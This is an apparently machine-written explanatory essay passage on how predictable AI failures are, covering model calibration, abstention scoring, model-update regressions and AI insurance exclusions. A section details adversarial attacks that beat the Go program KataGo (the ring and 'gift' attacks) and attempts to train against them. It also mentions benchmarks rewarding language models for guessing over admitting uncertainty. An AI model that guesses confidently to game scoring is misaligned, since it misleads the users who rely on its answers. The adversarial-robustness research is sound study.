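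How useful these warnings were also depended on the type of task. On the research tasks, most agents' most confident answers were at least a little more accurate than their answers overall. On the airline tasks, there was almost no difference for most agents, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit. A company that tested an agent's warnings on research tasks and then used it in customer service could be relying on confidence ratings that mean very little there.

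*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) found roughly the opposite strengths in mathematics. The researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of settling 100 conjectures, of which 87 remained after they removed unsuitable ones. The estimates were useful for ranking the problems but badly wrong as probabilities, so a mathematician could use them to decide what to try first but not to predict how many problems the model would solve. The model picked the problems itself and kept only those it gave at least a 50% chance, so the study can't show whether it recognises problems it can't solve.

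The clearest failure is in *SciPredict*, which tested 15 models on predicting the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, compared with about 20% for human experts. Both the models and the experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, but the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible.

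The experts must have given their highest rating to at most about a quarter of the questions, or their overall accuracy would have been above 20%. But a laboratory could rely on their predictions for those questions, and it had no way to identify a similarly reliable group among the models' predictions. The comparison slightly favours the experts, because each answered questions in their own specialism. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are also about a year old.

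Schneier and Sanders's claim that language models sound equally confident when right and wrong therefore no longer holds as a general rule. Many current models can give confidence ratings that partly predict their errors. But users usually have to ask for a rating, and the rating may be useless on a new type of task, where they most need a warning.

### How well do people know when they are wrong?

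People are often worse at this than the experts in *SciPredict*. In 2013 Ashley Meyer and colleagues asked 118 doctors to diagnose four written cases. The doctors were right 55% of the time on the two easier cases and 6% of the time on the two harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. On the harder cases, a doctor's confidence would have given a patient almost no warning that the diagnosis was probably wrong.

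Very strong confidence can mislead too. In experiments in the 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people general knowledge questions and had them state the odds that their answers were right. When people gave odds of a million to one, they were wrong 4% to 10% of the time.

Weather forecasters do much better. When American forecasters say there is a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. They make similar forecasts every day and soon find out whether they were right, while a doctor may never hear that a diagnosis was wrong. So an honest "I don't know" seems to depend partly on practice and feedback, and we can't assume that every human professional can give one reliably. Developers can give a model far more feedback of this kind than any doctor gets, at least on questions with known answers.

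### Declining to answer

A warning does the most good if the model stops when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points, and declining to answer scores 0. Answering is worthwhile only if

probability of being right > c / (1 + c)

If a test gives one point for a right answer and deducts nine for a wrong one, a model should answer only when it has more than a 90% chance of being right. Most benchmarks deduct nothing for wrong answers, so guessing never scores worse than declining to answer. In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued that this is one reason language models make things up.

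OpenAI illustrated the point that year with two models' results on a test of obscure facts:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. So developers can get a model to decline many of the questions it would otherwise get wrong while losing few right answers. But gpt-5-thinking-mini was still wrong on more than half of the questions it did answer, and someone would have to answer the 52% it declined.

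## Does a map of machine failures stay accurate?

A test result describes the version of the model that was tested. Knowledge of human error lasts longer because people change slowly. Bell and Williams still judged most of HEART's error-producing conditions fit for purpose after about thirty years, while warnings about GPT-3.5 Turbo's weak spots went out of date within a few years. Even a machine that doesn't change can have a weakness that goes unnoticed through years of use.

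### A hidden weakness in a Go program

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's by surrounding them. Computers have played it better than any person since about 2017. KataGo, released in 2019, is the strongest Go program that the public can download, and many professionals study with it. By 2022 it had a long record of superhuman play.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) described programs trained only to beat the Go program KataGo. Each attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. The first attacker got KataGo to end the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked only when KataGo did little or no looking ahead. The researchers fixed the problem by forbidding KataGo to pass while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 of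 its games.

They trained another attacker against the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. This attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring of its own, then surrounds that ring from outside. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often drops only one move before it loses the ring. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs.

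People can copy the trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, an amateur can copy it too.

### Training against the attack

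In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to include these rings in the starting positions of a small share of its training games. The original attacker soon almost never won, but researchers could retrain it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest until May 2024. The table shows how often each attacker won and how many continuations KataGo examined before each move. Examining more continuations usually makes KataGo harder to beat.

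| KataGo version | Attacker | Continuations examined | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the ring training | First ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |

The figures depend partly on how long the researchers trained each attacker, so the rise after May 2023 doesn't mean KataGo got worse. The "gift" attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture.

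Tseng and colleagues also tried stronger defences. For one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender nearly always beat the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 continuations. The new attacker won 4% when the defender examined 4,096, so the training helped. For another defence, they built a Go program on a different type of neural network, and it lost 78% of games to a retrained ring attack.

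KataGo was known in 2022 to misjudge large rings of stones, and this was still true in 2024. But the shapes that fooled it kept changing, and nobody had predicted the gift attack. Human players find the variations of the ring about equally easy to defend against, and an expert can quickly teach a novice how. KataGo was trained on many examples but mostly learned to handle only those.

It isn't clear whether the weakness still exists. The March and April 2026 announcements of strong new networks in KataGo's training log contain nothing about ring attacks, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of those networks.

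### What happens in ordinary games

These weaknesses don't make KataGo unreliable for studying an opening. As far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited them in about three years of play. Training the ring attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, and a normal opponent has little reason to play as strangely as the attacker does.

A match in July 2026 gives a better idea of KataGo's ordinary strength. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. By KataGo's scoring, that head start meant he began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead, with a 99% chance of winning. He also had five hours to think, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. He won that game by avoiding fights and securing territory, with no sign of the ring trick.

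KataGo's past games can be a good guide to how often it will lose to people who play normally, but they are a very bad guide to how it will do against someone looking for a weakness. This limitation matters more for a fraud detector or a spam filter, which faces opponents every day, than for a system that reads X-rays, which few people have a reason to make fail.

### When a better model makes a worse partner

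Developers usually replace a model long before anyone has studied it as closely as researchers have studied KataGo. The new version can cause problems even if it is more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. A new version is right 98% of the time, but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor may now accept wrong predictions about patients for whom the old system would have been right.

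Bansal and colleagues tested this with an online game. Workers inspected 150 objects with the help of an AI assistant called Marvin. For each object, they could accept Marvin's verdict or use a slower method that was always right but earned nothing. Accepting the verdict earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its mistakes followed a pattern. For example, it might be wrong about every blue square.

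A worker who always accepted would break even (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so the only way to make money was to learn the pattern. Someone who knew it perfectly would accept only the right verdicts and earn an average of 3.2 cents per object.

Halfway through the experiment, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% for some workers. Compared with workers whose Marvin stayed at 80%, they did better if the new version made no new kinds of mistake and worse if it did. Suppose the new version's mistakes don't overlap with the old ones at all, and a worker keeps accepting Marvin's verdicts except where the old version went wrong. Out of 100 objects, the worker will accept 65 right verdicts and 15 wrong ones, and earn an average of 0.2 cents per object, down from 3.2 before the update.

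Results stabilized again as workers learned the new pattern, so some of the harm was temporary. The game also made the pattern unusually easy to learn and penalized mistakes unusually heavily. In real work, many users never learn exactly where a model fails, even when researchers try to teach them, and they have less to lose when the pattern changes.

Bansal and colleagues proposed a simple measure of how far an update preserves what users have learned:

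compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Simple models that predicted reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital were all better overall when trained on 5,000 records instead of 200, but compatibility between the two versions ranged from 40% to 76%. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because a model trained on 200 records is crude and gets many cases right by luck.

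Developers can also train for compatibility directly by adding a penalty when the new version fails on a case the old one got right. This increased compatibility up to a point with little loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility could require giving up some of the improvement.

### Do newer language models lose old abilities?

Language models have the same problem. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, 2026) had successive versions of several models grade, from 0 to 3, how well a passage answers a search query, and compared the grades with people's. They kept the instructions the same and changed only the model.

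When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini as the grader, exact agreement with human grades fell from 56% to 36% on one set of passages and from 60% to 39% on another. Across both sets, 28% of all grades went from matching the human grade to not matching it, which is about half of the grades GPT-4o Mini had matched.

But with a different set of instructions, which broke the task into smaller questions, GPT-5 Mini agreed with people slightly more often than its predecessor, so it had not simply become worse at the job. Instructions that a company spent weeks adjusting to one model may suit the next one badly. Small updates were usually safer. Google released Gemini Flash 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 within three and a half months in 2026, and the last update lost only 2.3% of grades under the first set of instructions.

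Average scores can hide large changes in both directions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two versions of the small open model Qwen the same 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. The newer version's average was 2.8 points higher. It did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254, and the typical change on these questions was about nine answers out of ten. The newer Qwen did worse in law, while a new version of Llama, another open model, did worse in physics. There was almost no relationship between the questions on which the two models changed, so experience with one company's update would have helped little in predicting the effects of the other's.

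Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signs of which correct answers an update would spoil, using six updates to small open models. On multiple-choice questions that the old version had got right, low confidence from the new version was a good sign of a new error. It ranked a randomly chosen new error as riskier than a randomly chosen preserved answer 82% to 85% of the time. But users seldom know which questions the old version would have got right. Over all the questions, the figure was only 59% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

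Other signs worked better for programming, and none worked best everywhere. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This gave a clear overall gain in only one of the three examples they describe, because the old model also got some questions wrong that the new one had answered correctly. The models tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters and no extended reasoning, so the leading models may well behave differently.

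### Updates also remove failures

The strongest reply is that a map of failures often goes out of date because somebody has fixed the failures. When Yu and colleagues moved from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, they lost 6.7% of the grades but gained 21.8%. OpenAI's o1 had almost no trouble with some unusual tasks that GPT-4 had failed a year earlier. Nobody can update people this way. A newly trained radiologist is presumably as likely as an older one to miss a cancer because it is rare, so a hospital has to keep planning for such misses.

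If a list still warns about a weakness that no longer exists, someone wastes time on an unnecessary check, but a new weakness that isn't on the list can cause harm. Businesses should therefore care more about how many new failures an update brings, and how soon they find them, than about how many old warnings no longer apply.

Before switching models, an organisation that has kept a few thousand past cases can run the new model on all of them to look for changes. One run per case isn't enough, though. In Cacioli's tests on Llama, a single comparison missed 42% of the questions on which the model had really changed, and a quarter of the changes it found were noise. About three runs per question would have been fairly reliable.

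Retesting at every update works only for the kinds of case the organisation has kept. The organisation must also be able to stay with the old version while it tests, and AI companies eventually withdraw old models. Even a repair aimed at one known failure may not work, as Waymo's recall over school buses suggests. Still, an organisation that retests at every update will probably know more about its current model than one that relies on a published list.

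### How insurers price human mistakes

Insurers have a financial reason to get this right. They sell cover for the mistakes of doctors, lawyers and accountants without knowing who will make one. They need a rate and an average cost:

expected cost per customer = chance of a claim × average size of a claim

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 accountants, one in 100 has a claim each year, and the average claim costs $50,000. The expected cost is $500 per accountant. The insurer adds something for expenses, profit and bad years, and it can charge firms more if their work is riskier or they have a history of claims.

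The estimate has to come from past losses, and it takes many of them. If claims are independent, the margin of error for their rate is roughly

90% margin of error = 1.645 / √(number of claims)

To get within 5%, the insurer needs about 1,082 claims, which would take almost 11 years at 100 a year. Insurers shorten the wait by pooling their records. They can adjust for inflation and new laws, but they still have to assume that accountants will make mistakes about as often, and as expensively, as in the past.

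An AI model that is on the market for six months might produce 50 claims at the same pace, which gives a margin of error of 23%. By then its developer may have replaced it. An insurer doesn't need an accurate list of failures if it has an accurate claim rate. It could estimate that rate by combining claims from several versions, but only if the rate stays fairly steady from one to the next. That is possible, as Waymo kept updating its software during the insurance study that found far fewer injury claims against it than against human drivers.

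Losses that happen together are a harder problem, because the formula for the margin of error holds only if claims are independent, and copies of one model can all fail on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

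### Which AI losses are insurers excluding?

In the past, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they might have covered a loss involving it like any other. Fenwick, a law firm, describes a shift from this "silent" cover to policies that explicitly include AI or, more commonly, exclude it.

The most important exclusions come from Verisk, a company whose standard wording many American insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced optional clauses for general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims from other people. The broadest clause removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that the definition of generative AI covers any machine-based system trained on data that can create content or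 responses. Verisk said the clauses were meant to let insurers "generally exclude this emerging exposure".

The insurer W.R. Berkley went further with a clause it calls "absolute". According to the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, the clause removes cover from several types of professional and management policy for any claim arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI. The newsletter also lists AIG, Great American, Hamilton and Philadelphia Indemnity among the insurers that have filed their own exclusions with state regulators.

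An insurer can file an exclusion without using it. AIG said in 2025 that it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. In July 2026 the lawyer Alana McMullin told Carrier Management (2026) that she expected rapid adoption but that nobody yet knew how broad the exclusions would be. Later reports disagree about how common the exclusions are. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers remain silent on AI, while Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, describes exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies. Both could be true if the exclusions are still uncommon but spreading.

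These clauses can treat the same mistake differently depending on whether a person or an AI made it. If a junior accountant misreads a spreadsheet, the firm's professional policy will probably pay, but if a chatbot misreads it and the accountant signs the result, the insurer may argue that the claim arose from AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions, and mixed cases like this one seem likely to cause many of them.

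Most of the people explaining the exclusions have something to gain. In Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, Darryl Smith, a partner at the law firm Clyde & Co, says the clauses help insurers define, price and manage AI risks. The clauses also let insurers stop paying for losses they never charged for, and perhaps sell the cover back separately. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, who runs a broker that earns money by arranging cover, warning that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Hinton (2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI, thinks insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it.

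The exclusions are therefore fairly weak evidence that AI failures are harder to predict than human ones, because insurers might also exclude a risk that is merely new and has a short record. They reacted similarly to computer attacks. From 2020, Lloyd's of London required policies to say clearly whether they covered cyber losses, and many businesses now buy separate cyber insurance.

### What do sellers of AI cover rely on?

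Some insurers already cover AI. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that certain British insurers are adding explicit AI cover to their main business policies, while American insurers concentrate on excluding it. Specialists also sell separate policies. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and examines how each model was built and tested before covering it. A newer firm, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with audits against a safety standard that it helped to develop.

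In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling an AI insurance policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's. Armilla assesses a model before insuring it, and the policy can pay for losses if the model later does worse than expected from its test results. For example, it might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

This replaces the long record of claims with a test and an estimate of how likely the model is to get worse. It suits a gradual decline in ordinary use, which regular testing can detect, but is less suited to a weakness like KataGo's, where average results stay excellent until someone finds out how to exploit it. The sellers have an interest in presenting their tests as good enough, and none seems to have published enough claims data for outsiders to check whether the prices are right.
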